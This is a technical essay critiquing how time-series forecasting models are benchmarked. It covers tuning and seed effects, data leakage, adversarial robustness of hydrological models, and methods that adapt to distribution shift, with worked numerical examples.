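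PatchTST, published in 2023, cuts each series into short blocks and applies attention to the blocks, so each block already contains some of the series' order. It beat the earlier Transformers and lost to DLinear only occasionally. The 2022 result was therefore good evidence against the Transformers of that time, but not against attention in general.

Later rankings also depend on tuning. TSLib, a widely used benchmark library, compares models in two ways, once with the same settings for all and once with a search for each model. Brigato and colleagues report these average MSEs for three of its models:

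| | Same settings | Separate search |
|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.342 | 0.317 |
| N-BEATS | 0.371 | 0.313 |
| PatchTST | 0.373 | 0.305 |

The order reverses completely between the two columns, but tuning may not be the only difference between them, because TSLib doesn't give the context lengths or describe the search. Identical settings favour whichever model they suit, so an equal number of tuning trials for each model is usually the better control.

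Copying baseline scores from an earlier paper also leaves tuning uncontrolled, because developers can keep tuning the new model while the copied scores stay fixed. *TimeMachine* (2024), which introduces a forecaster built from Mamba blocks, uses the same normalization and evaluation protocol as PatchTST and iTransformer but takes its baseline scores from the iTransformer paper.

### No champions

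Brigato and colleagues tuned five models on 14 datasets, with 40 trials for each model on each dataset. The trials varied model size, learning rate, number of layers and input length (from 96 to 512). They then trained the best version of each model with three seeds. If the models were equally good, each would have an average rank of 3. By MSE, PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer each had an average rank of 2.93, TimeMixer 3.00 and DLinear 3.21. By contrast, the papers that introduced PatchTST, TimeMixer and TimeXer had each reported that the new model had the lowest MSE in more than 80% of comparisons.

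The average error gives a different impression, because one dataset dominates it. iTransformer's average MSE was 0.570, well below TimeXer's 0.712 and DLinear's 0.797. Without MotorImagery, a dataset of brain-activity recordings, the three averages are 0.483, 0.486 and 0.505. The choice of forecast horizons also affects the ranking. When Brigato and colleagues left out one horizon at a time, three different models came first. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) criticises the field for competing for small gains in average error at fixed horizons such as 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps.

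The ranking of models also depended on the random seed. On Beijing air-quality data, PatchTST ranked second of five models by its best run (MSE 0.576) but last by its average over three runs (0.864). A user who can do several runs and has validation data to choose among them may get close to the best result, but for anyone else the average is the better guide.

An extended version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato et al., 2026), tests eight models and reaches the same conclusion. The position paper *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* argues that developers often treat such differences as implementation details, and that this leads to contradictory results about architectures.

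Even the batch size can affect a ranking, because some test code discards the last batch if it is incomplete. Qiu and colleagues drew attention to this in 2024 with their benchmark TFB. With 2,545 test windows, batches of 32 leave out 17 windows and batches of 512 leave out 497. Because the windows are in time order, the code discards the latest ones, where drift has had the most time to build up.

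Dropping the final incomplete batch from an evaluation can change which model has the lower error. Suppose model A has an error of 1 throughout, while model B has an error of 0.95 on the first 2,048 windows and 1.5 on the last 497. With batches of 512, the last 497 windows are dropped and B has the lower error, 0.95 against 1. With batches of 32, only 17 windows are dropped, so B's error is 1.05 and A's is lower. Scoring every window avoids this problem.

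### Splitting a score into three parts

A ranking doesn't show why one model scores higher. Song and Ding (2026), in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity*, split a model's score into three parts. Let the vector $y$ contain all the outcomes in the test. Train the model $M$ times with different seeds or subsamples, and let $f_m$ be the forecasts of run $m$ and $\bar f$ their average. The average score compared with always predicting zero is

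$$R^2=1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\frac{\lVert y-f_m\rVert^2}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

Write each error as $(y-\bar f)-(f_m-\bar f)$. When we square this and average over the runs, the cross-term disappears, because deviations from an average sum to zero:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\lVert y-f_m\rVert^2=\lVert y\rVert^2-2\langle y,\bar f\rangle+\lVert\bar f\rVert^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\lVert f_m-\bar f\rVert^2$$

Now define

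$$a=\frac{\langle y,\bar f\rangle}{\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert\bar f\rVert},\qquad g=\frac{\lVert\bar f\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert},\qquad u=\frac{\frac1M\sum_m\lVert f_m-\bar f\rVert^2}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

The alignment $a$ is close to a correlation between forecasts and outcomes if both average about zero. The size $g$ compares the magnitude of the average forecast with that of the outcomes, and the instability $u$ is the disagreement between runs. Dividing the expanded error by $\lVert y\rVert^2$ and subtracting it from 1 gives

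$$R^2=2ag-g^2-u$$

With $a=0.1$, $g=0.5$ and $u=0.05$, the score is $0.10-0.25-0.05=-0.20$, so the model does worse than predicting zero. Averaging the runs removes $u$ and raises the score to $-0.15$. For a given alignment $a$, $2ag-g^2$ is highest when $g=a$. Multiplying the averaged forecast by $a/g=0.2$ lowers $g$ to $0.1$ and raises the score to $0.02-0.01=+0.01$.

A second model with $a=0.05$, $g=0.05$ and $u=0$ scores 0.0025. Its raw score is much higher than the first model's, but the first model contains more information about the outcomes and scores higher after averaging and rescaling. The scaling factor must be estimated from earlier data to avoid leaking test information. With a signal this weak, estimating the factor as 0.4 instead of 0.2 would bring the first model's score back to zero.

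### Rankings at three lengths of history

Song and Ding applied this split to the daily returns of 17 US industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016. They refitted each model every month on the last 16 months, the last 64 months or all data since September 1987, using six seeds. The table shows the models that receive a single day's inputs. Ridge regression is a linear model with a penalty on large weights. A random forest averages many decision trees, and XGBoost adds trees one after another to correct the remaining error.

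| Rank | 16 months | 64 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random forest 0.355 | Tuned ridge 0.367 | Tuned ridge 0.360 |
| 2 | Tuned ridge 0.352 | XGBoost 0.342 | Fixed ridge 0.339 |
| 3 | XGBoost 0.332 | Random forest 0.337 | Small network 0.330 |
| 4 | Small network 0.287 | Fixed ridge 0.326 | Medium network 0.327 |
| 5 | Medium network 0.279 | Small network 0.323 | XGBoost 0.323 |
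| 6 | Fixed ridge −0.091 | Medium network 0.319 | Random forest 0.295 |

The forest ranks first at 16 months and last with full history. Its lead is within the variation between seeds, but its deficit is much larger. Among models that receive the last 60 days of inputs, XGBoost leads at 16 and 64 months, and a small Transformer overtakes it with full history, by 0.320 to 0.315.

These scores are suspiciously high. An $R^2$ of 0.35 requires an alignment of about 0.6, which would be extraordinary for forecasts of daily returns. The likely explanation is that, according to the appendix, each model maps the inputs of day $t$ to the return of the same day, and the 60-day windows also end on day $t$. The inputs include the market's return and the returns of 94 portfolios sorted by company characteristics. Song and Ding describe only one set of inputs, the 17 industry returns, as coming from the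 previous day.

According to this description, the model uses same-day market data. Those data are available only once the market closes, when the industry returns are known too. The score near 0.35 therefore measures how well a model explains a day's returns from other returns on that day, not how well it forecasts them.

Song and Ding do predict the next day's return on a separate panel of individual stocks. The scores they list there are between −0.0020 and −0.0010, slightly worse than predicting zero. Single stocks are noisier than industry portfolios, and the two datasets cover different years, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

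Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, assembled the same 129 inputs and reported an $R^2$ of 0.049 at monthly frequency. They too describe only the industry returns as lagged. They also assign each monthly value of 15 other series to every trading day of its month, so inputs at the start of a month could contain information from its end. If daily returns are independent, a month's total return explains only about 1/21 of the variance in daily returns, so this leak can't account for an $R^2$ of 0.35. Anyone who reuses the data should still check the date of every input.

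### Why the forest fell

The models in the table have the same inputs and task, so their ranking shows that training history matters, even though the scores aren't forecasts. Song and Ding conclude that such reversals come from forecasts that grow too large, but their own figures contradict this for the forest.

| | Alignment $a$ | Size $g$ | Instability $u$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 16 months | 0.609 | 0.601 | 0.016 | 0.355 |
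| Random forest, full history | 0.555 | 0.544 | 0.013 | 0.295 |
| Tuned ridge, 16 months | 0.610 | 0.680 | 0.016 | 0.352 |
| Tuned ridge, full history | 0.604 | 0.587 | 0.004 | 0.360 |
| Fixed ridge, 16 months | 0.512 | 0.950 | 0.162 | −0.091 |

The forest's predictions became smaller with more history, and their size is close to the best value, $g=a$, in both cases. Its score fell because its alignment fell, which rescaling cannot fix, while tuned ridge kept its alignment. But oversized predictions explain much of fixed ridge's failure at 16 months, where averaging and rescaling would raise the score from −0.091 to 0.262.

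On the stock panel, Song and Ding multiplied each model's forecasts by a factor fitted on the preceding 12 months. The gaps between XGBoost and the neural networks shrank from between 0.20 and 1.03 to less than 0.00015. They infer that the models hardly differed in alignment, but the factors were close to zero, and any forecast multiplied by nearly zero scores nearly zero, whatever its alignment. The experiment shows that oversized forecasts caused the gaps, but it doesn't show that the models were equally well aligned.

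Capponi and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain why training history affects models differently. The bound is the sum of how badly the model class fits the current relationship, the estimation noise, and the largest distance between the present and any period in the training window. A longer window reduces the noise but may include a more distant regime. Flexible models have more estimation noise, so they tend to need longer windows. In one example, the relationship drifts by $\eta$ per period. Ignoring constants, the best window is $\eta^{-1/2}$ periods for a linear model and $\eta^{-3/5}$ for a flexible one. With $\eta=0.0001$, the best windows are 100 and about 250 periods.

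Using the same training window for both models therefore favors one of them, since 100 periods would suit the linear model and 250 the flexible one. A tester can report every combination of model and window, or use earlier data to choose a window for each model. If the model and window change together, either could explain a difference in results. Capponi and colleagues found that in three recessions, ridge regression trained on 64 months beat a random forest trained on all history in more than half of the industries. To separate the effects of model and window, they also trained a random forest on 64 months.

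### Four more reversals in the same results

Song and Ding's results also contain reversals from other items on the list of controls. All scores in the table are $R^2$.

| What changes | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Look-back, 64 months of training | 20 days: small network 0.057, fixed ridge −0.213 | 60 days: fixed ridge 0.108, small network −0.012 |
| Information in the input, 16 months | One day for both: XGBoost 0.332, small network 0.287 | 60 days for XGBoost only: small network 0.287, XGBoost 0.281 |
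| Tuning, 16 months, one-day inputs | Fixed penalty: XGBoost 0.332, ridge −0.091 | Tuned penalty: ridge 0.352, XGBoost 0.332 |
| Runs averaged, 16 months, 60-day inputs | Single runs: RNN 0.278, Transformer 0.271 | Six runs: Transformer 0.319, RNN 0.312 |

The last row reflects a difference in compute. The Transformer's runs differ more from one another than the RNN's do, so it gains more from averaging. If one developer reports an average of six runs and another reports a single run, the first has used six times as much training compute, and anyone comparing the results should report that difference.

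More input doesn't always help. At 16 months, XGBoost did worse with 60 days of inputs than with one, perhaps because it had 60 times as many inputs to choose from. A longer look-back also leaves fewer days to train on, unless the tester allows inputs from before the training window. With a 60-day look-back, the first 59 of about 330 days lack a full set of inputs and can't be used.

Input length also changes the size of some models. The small network has about 83,000 parameters for each industry with 20 days of input and 248,000 with 60, while the Transformer has at most about 13,000 with either input length. To equalize parameter counts, the tester would have to make the network much narrower. The larger network scored lower here, so its size gave it no advantage. A fair report lists each model's parameter count and training time next to its error.

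Song and Ding controlled tuning better than most. For each model they tuned, they chose among eight candidate settings once a year, using earlier data. But they did not tune the random forest or the fixed ridge, and the neural networks used the last months of their data only to decide when to stop training. In the 16-month window, the networks' weights were therefore fitted to the first 12 months, while ridge and the tree models were fitted to all 16. XGBoost's lead over the Transformer at 16 months may partly reflect its being fitted to the four most recent months. Training the tree models on the same 12 months would show how much of the lead comes from that difference.

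### A river model under attack

Comparing models under attack requires the same controls, plus an attack that works on both models. TimeMoE, for example, looked robust until a query-only attack replaced the gradient attack. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) compares two models of river flow, HBV and an LSTM, in 1,347 German catchments. HBV is a conceptual model that tracks water through five stores, such as snow and soil. Its 14 main parameters are calibrated for each catchment. The LSTM uses one set of weights for all catchments and 16 learned numbers to describe each one.

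Both models predict daily discharge from precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration. The published LSTMs for this dataset also received solar radiation, so the researchers trained a new LSTM without it. They tested both models on 2011–2020 and attacked them with FGSM, changing each daily value by up to 0.2 millimetres or degrees, which is less than the usual error in the weather data. They scored the forecasts by Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, bias and variability and equals 1 for a perfect forecast.

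| Median over catchments | LSTM | HBV |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, clean | 0.833 | 0.681 |
| Efficiency, attacked | 0.728 | 0.517 |
| Rise in MSE in a catchment | 0.075 | 0.133 |

The attacked LSTM still scores higher than the clean HBV, so it is clearly the better forecaster in this test. Whether it is more robust depends on the measure. The LSTM's error, taken as 1 minus the median efficiency, rises from 0.167 to 0.272, while HBV's rises from 0.319 to 0.483. The LSTM's increase is smaller in absolute terms but larger in relative terms (63% versus 51%).

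The study checks for this by grouping catchments by clean efficiency. In the group between 0.8 and 0.9, the median loss was 0.075 for the LSTM and 0.117 for HBV, and the LSTM also lost less in every other group. This is good evidence that the LSTM's higher clean efficiency doesn't explain the result. But each model's catchments are grouped by that model's own score, so the same group can contain different catchments for each model. Comparing the models only in catchments where both have about the same clean efficiency would remove that difference.

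HBV and the LSTM had unequal training data. HBV's parameters were calibrated on 1970–1999, while the final LSTM was trained on 1981–2010, which ends just before the test period. The LSTM also learned from all catchments together and had a search of 200 trials. Calibrating HBV on 1981–2010 would be a simple test of how much the years matter.

The one-step attack used here, FGSM, may have been close to the worst case, although one-step attacks are normally weak. FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear model, and in the one catchment examined in detail, each day's predicted discharge changed almost in proportion to the size of the perturbation. The researchers also tried an iterative attack in several catchments and report little difference, but they don't show those results.

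It is harder to decide how a good model should respond to the altered weather. An extra 0.2 millimetres of rain every day adds up to 73 millimetres a year, and in a real catchment that water has to evaporate, stay in storage or reach the river. Unlike the LSTM, HBV has to account for all of it. The LSTM's smaller response could therefore mean that it ignores false rain, or that it reacts too little to real rain. The study leaves open whether the observed sensitivity is desirable or a flaw. Comparing both models' responses with measured runoff after small differences in rainfall would help answer that question.

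Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, used a more closely matched design to compare three methods that learn to represent time series without labels. All three had the same embedding size, batch size and attack limit on 128 datasets. TS2Vec was the most robust, losing at most 8%, which Kroll attributes to its comparison of representations at several time scales. But the methods differ in both training task and network. Training the same network separately on each task would show which difference matters.

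### Are liquid networks robust by nature?

Some claims go further and attribute robustness to an architecture itself. A liquid neural network is a recurrent network whose hidden state $s$ follows a differential equation,

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}+q(s,x)\Big)s+q(s,x)\,A$$

where $q$ is a small network and $\tau$ and $A$ are learned constants. The state forgets with a time constant of $\tau/(1+\tau q)$, which depends on the input. With $\tau=10$, it is 5 when $q=0.1$ and 1 when $q=0.9$, so the network can hold on to old information in some conditions and drop it quickly in others.

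In 2023, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues published *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* in Science Robotics. They trained networks to fly a drone to a target from camera images by imitating human pilots, then tested them in places with very different scenery. The liquid networks transferred better than the other networks tested, including LSTMs. The abstract calls this level of robustness exclusive to liquid networks.

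"Exclusive" is too strong for any experiment that compares only a handful of architectures, because an untested network might perform as well. The mechanism also isn't unique to liquid networks. An LSTM's forget gate and Mamba's update rule both make the speed of forgetting depend on the input. In Mamba, that dependence may be a weakness, since short trigger texts can overwrite its hidden state.

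A test of whether the liquid equation improves robustness would replace only the recurrent part of the network and keep the demonstrations, image encoder, image augmentation, number of frames and tuning budget the same. The image encoder matters most, because if it learns to ignore the background, the network will cope with new scenery whichever recurrent part follows. Giving the LSTM and the liquid network the same pretrained, frozen encoder would directly test whether the recurrent part makes a difference.

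A fair comparison also requires several training runs of each architecture. Suppose one network reaches the target in 18 of 20 flights and another in 14 of 20. The difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 12 points, and variation between training runs adds to that uncertainty.

Work on other recurrent networks gives little reason to expect an architecture's robustness to hold across tasks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* cites one study in which small perturbations raised an LSTM's error by more than 25%, and another in which simple attacks raised the error of LSTM weather models tenfold. In a third, LSTMs were more robust than GRUs and plain RNNs. The paper concludes that robustness probably depends on the task, the data and the evaluation, and is not a fixed property of any single architecture.

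The drone result is best read as evidence about one task and one kind of shift. It doesn't show that a liquid network would forecast electricity demand accurately after households switch to heat pumps, or withstand a tampered meter. Each claim would need a separate test comparing the liquid network with an LSTM given the same inputs, history and tuning.

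## Judging methods that adapt to shift

To handle a shift in the data, developers can change a model's architecture, or they can keep it and change the model's input, its training objective, its weights after deployment, or the context it receives. These methods differ in what they require once the data have shifted.

| What changes | Example | What it needs after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Reversible instance normalization | The current window |
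| Training objective | Worst-group or invariant training | Nothing, but the training data must cover several conditions |
| Deployed weights | Test-time adaptation | Recent inputs, without outcomes |
| Context | Change dates given to a frozen model | The date of the change |

### Rescaling the input

Reversible instance normalization (RevIN) is the usual form of instance normalization in forecasting. After rescaling each window by its own mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$, it multiplies the values by a learned number $\alpha$ and adds a learned number $\beta$. It undoes both steps on the output of the network $f$:

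$$\tilde x=\alpha\,\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}+\beta,\qquad \hat y=\sigma_x\,\frac{f(\tilde x)-\beta}{\alpha}+\mu_x$$

Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, trained PatchTST with five seeds and tested it on users and dates that were both absent from training. The table gives the MSE for forecasts 24 steps ahead from 168 past steps. Standard normalization applies the same mean and standard deviation, computed from the training data, to every window.

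| | Standard normalization | RevIN | RevIN without $\alpha$ and $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Solar power | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Road traffic | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.30 |

RevIN's learned parameters add no benefit. Its large gain on the electricity data was measured on new users as well as new dates. Electricity use differs far more between a household and a factory than it usually does for either from one year to the next, so the gain doesn't measure how well RevIN handles change over time. On the traffic data, RevIN raised the error by 12% to 19% in all four combinations of window and horizon. Berthelier and colleagues explain that the traffic data shift little, and that rescaling moved the training and test distributions further apart. RevIN also hides the level from the network, which matters when the level is informative, as with a car park that is 95%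 full and so can't gain another 20%.

A few extreme readings can also make RevIN fail. When Fu and Yang (2025) added it to DLinear on electricity data in *Noise or Signal?*, the MSE for 96-step forecasts rose from 13.3 to 104.0. The MAE only doubled, so a small number of very bad forecasts probably caused most of the increase in MSE. Suppose a load stays near 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and one of 336 readings is a faulty 1,000. The window's mean rises to 13 and its standard deviation to 54, so when RevIN rescales the network's output, an error of 0.1 becomes an error of 5.4 in the forecast. RevIN is meant to handle changes of level, but it can therefore make a model more vulnerable to an attacker who controls a single reading.

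Replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and a median-based measure of spread reduced the MSE to 12.9. But when forecasting exchange rates 720 steps ahead, the same replacement gave an MSE of 0.80, compared with 0.35 without normalization. Fu and Yang then chose the normalizer for each dataset by how often the data's level changes abruptly, but this did worse than using the median version everywhere. *NoRIN* (2026) points out that none of these versions can change the shape of a distribution, because they only shift and rescale it.

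### Changing the training objective

Worst-group training divides the training data into groups $g$, such as seasons, and minimises the highest average loss in any group:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;R_g(f_\theta),\qquad R_g(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

Worst-group training computes every group's loss at each step, gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, and updates the model. Suppose one model has an error of 2 in summer and 8 in winter, and another has errors of 4 and 5. If 90% of the data come from summer, their average errors are 2.6 and 4.1. The first model is therefore better under ordinary training, which minimizes average error, but the second is better under worst-group training because its highest error is 5 rather than 8.

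Invariant risk minimization, the method that failed on the slow and fast waves in *WOODS*, adds a penalty instead:

$$\min_\theta\sum_g\left[R_g(f_\theta)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dc}R_g(c\,f_\theta)\Big|_{c=1}\right)^2\right]$$

The derivative is zero when multiplying the forecasts by a constant $c$ wouldn't lower the loss in that group. If a cue's effect is twice as large in one period as in another, a model that relies on it will predict too little in the first or too much in the second, and the penalty discourages this. Neither method can help much if the groups don't differ from each other in the way that the future will differ from them.

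Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, compared both methods with RevIN and with their own method, ShifTS. It is aimed at cases where the relation between the target and other series changes, and works as follows:

1. Normalize the input window with RevIN.
2. Forecast the target and a summary of the other series. In training, this summary is a weighted sum of slices from their past and future, and the weights favour slices that help predict the target throughout the training period.
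3. Use a small network to turn the predicted summary into a correction to the target forecast.
4. Undo the normalization.

The table gives the MSE of Crossformer, a Transformer, averaged over four horizons.

| | Flu cases | Exchange rates | Transformer station 1 | Transformer station 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.705 | 0.819 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| Worst-group training | 2.285 | 0.821 | 0.278 | 1.150 |
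| Invariant risk minimization | 2.248 | 0.846 | 0.201 | 0.878 |
| RevIN | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| ShifTS | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

RevIN alone achieves 95% to 99% of the improvement that ShifTS makes over ordinary training. The rest of ShifTS lowers the error by a further 18% on flu cases but only 1% on exchange rates. The comparison also disadvantages the two group-based methods. The datasets have no labelled regimes, so the groups were equal stretches of time, and a stretch that ends in the middle of a regime gives these methods little useful information.

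It is less clear that ShifTS's remaining gain comes from handling concept drift, because none of the datasets has a known change in the relation between series. Zhao and colleagues found larger gains where the future values of the other series carry more information about the target. That fits their explanation, but it would also happen if the extra network simply made better use of those series. They left out traffic, electricity and weather data because these shift little, so their tests can't reveal harm on stable data. Berthelier and colleagues found that RevIN does harm on traffic data.

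### Fine-tuning by reward

Ordinary fine-tuning of a foundation model raises the probability of the outcomes in the new training data. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRFT*, use reinforcement learning instead:

1. Discard training windows that the pretrained model finds too easy or too hard, judging by how many outcomes fall inside its prediction intervals.
2. For each remaining window, draw eight forecasts from the model.
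3. Score each part of each forecast, mostly by its distance from the true outcome and partly by whether it varies in a similar way.
4. Make forecasts with above-average scores more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model.

Across eight datasets, this method averaged 10.2% lower MSE and 7.0% lower MAE than supervised fine-tuning. The results also include the frozen model, whose MAE of 3.827 on weather data from Jena changes the comparison on that dataset.

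| Share of training data used | Supervised fine-tuning | TimeRFT |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.932 | 3.730 |
| 20% | 4.076 | 3.824 |
| 50% | 3.931 | 3.837 |
| 100% | 3.915 | 3.865 |

Supervised fine-tuning did worse than the frozen model at every size, and TimeRFT did worse than the frozen model at the two largest. Someone who compared only the two fine-tuning methods on the full data would have chosen TimeRFT, even though the frozen model did better.

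TimeRFT's gain depends on combining reinforcement learning with window selection and the scoring terms. On European electricity load with 20% of the training data, supervised fine-tuning had an MSE of 6.47 (in scaled units), and plain reinforcement learning had 6.54. Supervised fine-tuning with the same window selection and similar scoring terms reached 6.27, while the full method reached 4.20. TimeRFT also took 24 minutes to train on one dataset, compared with 14 for supervised fine-tuning, so a fair comparison would let the supervised version use the extra time for tuning.

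Li and colleagues present the results as evidence of generalization under shift, but the test windows cover at most 20 days on six of the eight datasets. A period that short may contain very little shift.

### Updating the deployed weights

Test-time adaptation starts after deployment and works without outcomes. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, apply it to a convolutional network with batch normalization. Its layers rescale hidden values using means and variances stored from training, then multiply the result by a learned $\gamma$ and add a learned $\beta$. Each day, their algorithm does the following:

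1. Collect the last 64 input windows.
2. Measure how uncertain the model is about them.
3. If the uncertainty is above its 80th percentile on validation data, replace the stored means and variances with those of the recent windows, and change nothing else.
4. Otherwise, take five gradient steps on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and leave all other weights fixed.
5. Forecast the next day.

Adjusting a normalization layer's scale parameter $\gamma$ can exactly cancel a change of scale in its input. If the layer's stored mean is zero and drift doubles every value entering it, halving $\gamma$ restores the original output.

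Without outcomes, the gradient steps need a substitute for the error. For numerical forecasts, Wu and colleagues minimise how much the forecast varies when they alter the input slightly. A constant forecast would score perfectly on this. For predicting whether a price will rise, they minimise the entropy of the predicted probability $p$, together with a term that penalises changes under small alterations of the input:

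$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Entropy is lowest when the model is certain, whether or not it is right. Suppose prices rise on half of all days and the model predicts a rise with probability 0.52 every day. Its average log loss is 0.694. If adaptation pushes the probability to 0.8, the predicted direction stays the same but the loss increases to 0.916.

The first experiment adds artificial shifts to data from a transformer station. Wu and colleagues conclude that adapting $\gamma$ and $\beta$ works best under gradual drift, but their table reports only one method for each kind of shift, so it can't show this. Their evidence is a plot of error over time for one drift, in which the adapted model does better towards the end. That drift changes only level and scale, so a frozen model with RevIN would be the obvious comparison. Every configuration in the table also did worse than a simple baseline.

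The second experiment trains on market data from 2000 to 2016 and predicts the daily direction of two US share funds and the euro–dollar rate from 2020 to 2025.

| Share of days correct | SPY (S&P 500) | QQQ (Nasdaq-100) | Euro–dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 50.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| New means and variances only | 49.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Gradient steps on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ | 51.2% | 46.3% | 51.6% |

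With about 1,500 trading days, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so most of the differences could be chance. The fall to 46.3% is the clearest sign of harm. On SPY, the gradient steps gave the highest accuracy but a significantly higher daily loss than the frozen model. Overconfidence would produce this combination, although the two figures may come from different runs. The study recommends refreshing the means and variances by default. Its loss test supports this on the two share funds. On the euro–dollar rate, the sign of the test statistic means that the refresh did worse, which contradicts the note beside it that the refresh was significantly better.

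Bishi and colleagues had a similar problem on San Diego weekends, where their adapter improved its training loss and increased the forecast error.

### Giving a frozen model the change date

Sometimes people know when a change will come, as with a new law or a central bank meeting. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, study how much a model gains from knowing the date. A model that doesn't know it can consider every possible change point $k$, make a forecast $m_k$ from the data after $k$, and weight each forecast by the probability $\alpha_k$ that the change happened there:

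$$\hat y=\sum_k\alpha_k\,m_k$$

Suppose a forecaster sees the readings 10, 10, 10, 14. If the level changed at the last reading, the best forecast is about 14, and if it didn't, the average of 11 is reasonable. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the combined forecast is 12.5. A forecaster who knows that the level changed at the last reading can forecast 14. On synthetic data, small Transformers trained on many such sequences came close to the best possible forecasts, whether or not they were told when the change happened.

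Dudley and colleagues give a pretrained model the date of a change by turning each series into a table with one row per time step and a column for the distance to that date. The model's weights stay fixed. They tested this on infectious disease data from Thailand around policy changes between 1980 and 2021, forecasting the next three observations. Including the date lowered the error by about 25% for forecasts made just before the change, and the advantage faded as data from after the change arrived.

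Two features of the test make that 25% an optimistic estimate. First, every version of the model, including the one without the date, received a column showing whether the policy would push cases up or down, so the figure measures how much the date helps when the direction of the change is already known. Second, the model received all the other episodes as examples, including later ones, so a forecast for 1990 could draw on outcomes from 2010.

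The financial test adds the time to the nearest meeting of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee as an input. The abstract describes the task as volatility forecasting, but the experiment predicts the next day's value of the federal funds rate and the S&P 500. Adding the input lowered the MAE for both series. The test doesn't include a baseline that repeats today's value, which is hard to beat one day ahead. The meeting dates come from historical records, so they may include the two emergency rate cuts of March 2020, in which case the input would reveal meetings that nobody had announced yet. Repeating the test with scheduled meetings only, and again with randomly chosen dates, would show whether the gain comes from advance knowledge of the calendar.

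### Five controls

A method that adapts to shift should be compared with a frozen model to see whether adapting helps at all, with plain retraining on recent data to see whether a special method is necessary, and with a simple baseline to see whether the result is useful. It should also be tested on a period without shift, to check whether it does harm on the ordinary days that make up most of a deployment. At each point in the test, the method should learn only from outcomes that would have been available by that time in deployment.

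| | Wu and colleagues | Dudley and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen or unadapted model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain retraining on recent data | No | Finance only | No | Partly |
| Simple baseline | Synthetic data only | No | No | No |
| Period without shift | No | Partly | No | No |
| Only outcomes available by then | Yes | Not for diseases | Yes | Yes |

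Li and colleagues are rated "Partly" because they fine-tune on the same data in the ordinary way but don't test a version trained only on the latest data. In the disease study, the forecasts made well before the change are a partial test for harm.

The rule about outcomes is easy to break when the forecast horizon is long. Suppose demand is 100 every day until 9 April and 110 from 10 April. Each evening, a frozen model forecasts demand 30 days ahead, always predicting 100, and an adapter corrects the forecast by adding the latest observed error.

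The first wrong forecast is the one made on 11 March for 10 April. Nobody can know its error before the evening of 10 April. The first corrected forecast is therefore the one made that evening for 10 May, and the forecasts for the 30 days from 10 April to 9 May are all off by 10.

A careless backtest of 30-day-ahead forecasts stores each forecast in the same row as its outcome and lets the adapter read the previous day's row. On 12 March, the adapter then reads the error of the forecast for 10 April and uses it to correct the forecast for 11 April, so it adapts to a change a month before the change happens.

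| 10 April to 8 June | Days missed | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 60 | 10 |
| Adapter with outcomes as they arrive | 30 | 5 |
| Adapter in the careless backtest | 1 | 0.17 |

Retraining has the same delay, so it should follow the same schedule as the method it is compared with. If the model forecasts all of the next 30 days each evening, the first day's error is known a day later, so the adapter can use it sooner. Methods that need only inputs can adapt before outcomes are known, but their inputs on 11 March contain no sign of the change. Only someone who knew the date and likely effect of the change in advance could have avoided the 30 misses.

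### Does training against attacks also help under shift?

There is a mathematical reason to expect that it might. Let $B_\epsilon(P)$ contain every distribution that one can make from the training distribution $P$ by moving each input by at most $\epsilon$ and leaving its outcome unchanged. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)=\max_{Q\in B_\epsilon(P)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

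The left side is the loss that adversarial training minimises, and the right side is the average loss under the worst nearby distribution. They are equal because choosing the worst distribution means choosing the worst new position for every input. A model with a low worst-case error therefore has a low error under any shift in this set, such as a sensor that drifts out of calibration by less than $\epsilon$.

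Many shifts in forecasting don't meet the condition that outcomes stay unchanged. Suppose demand has been near 100. One model repeats the last reading, and another, after adversarial training, forecasts 20 plus 0.8 times the last reading. If an attacker adds 10 to the reading, the first forecast moves by 10 and the second by 8. But if demand really rises to 110 and stays there, the first model is right and the second forecasts 108. If demand rises to 150 and stays there, the second model forecasts 140, which is 10 too low. Adversarial training has made the second model more accurate when readings are false, but less accurate when the level of demand really changes.

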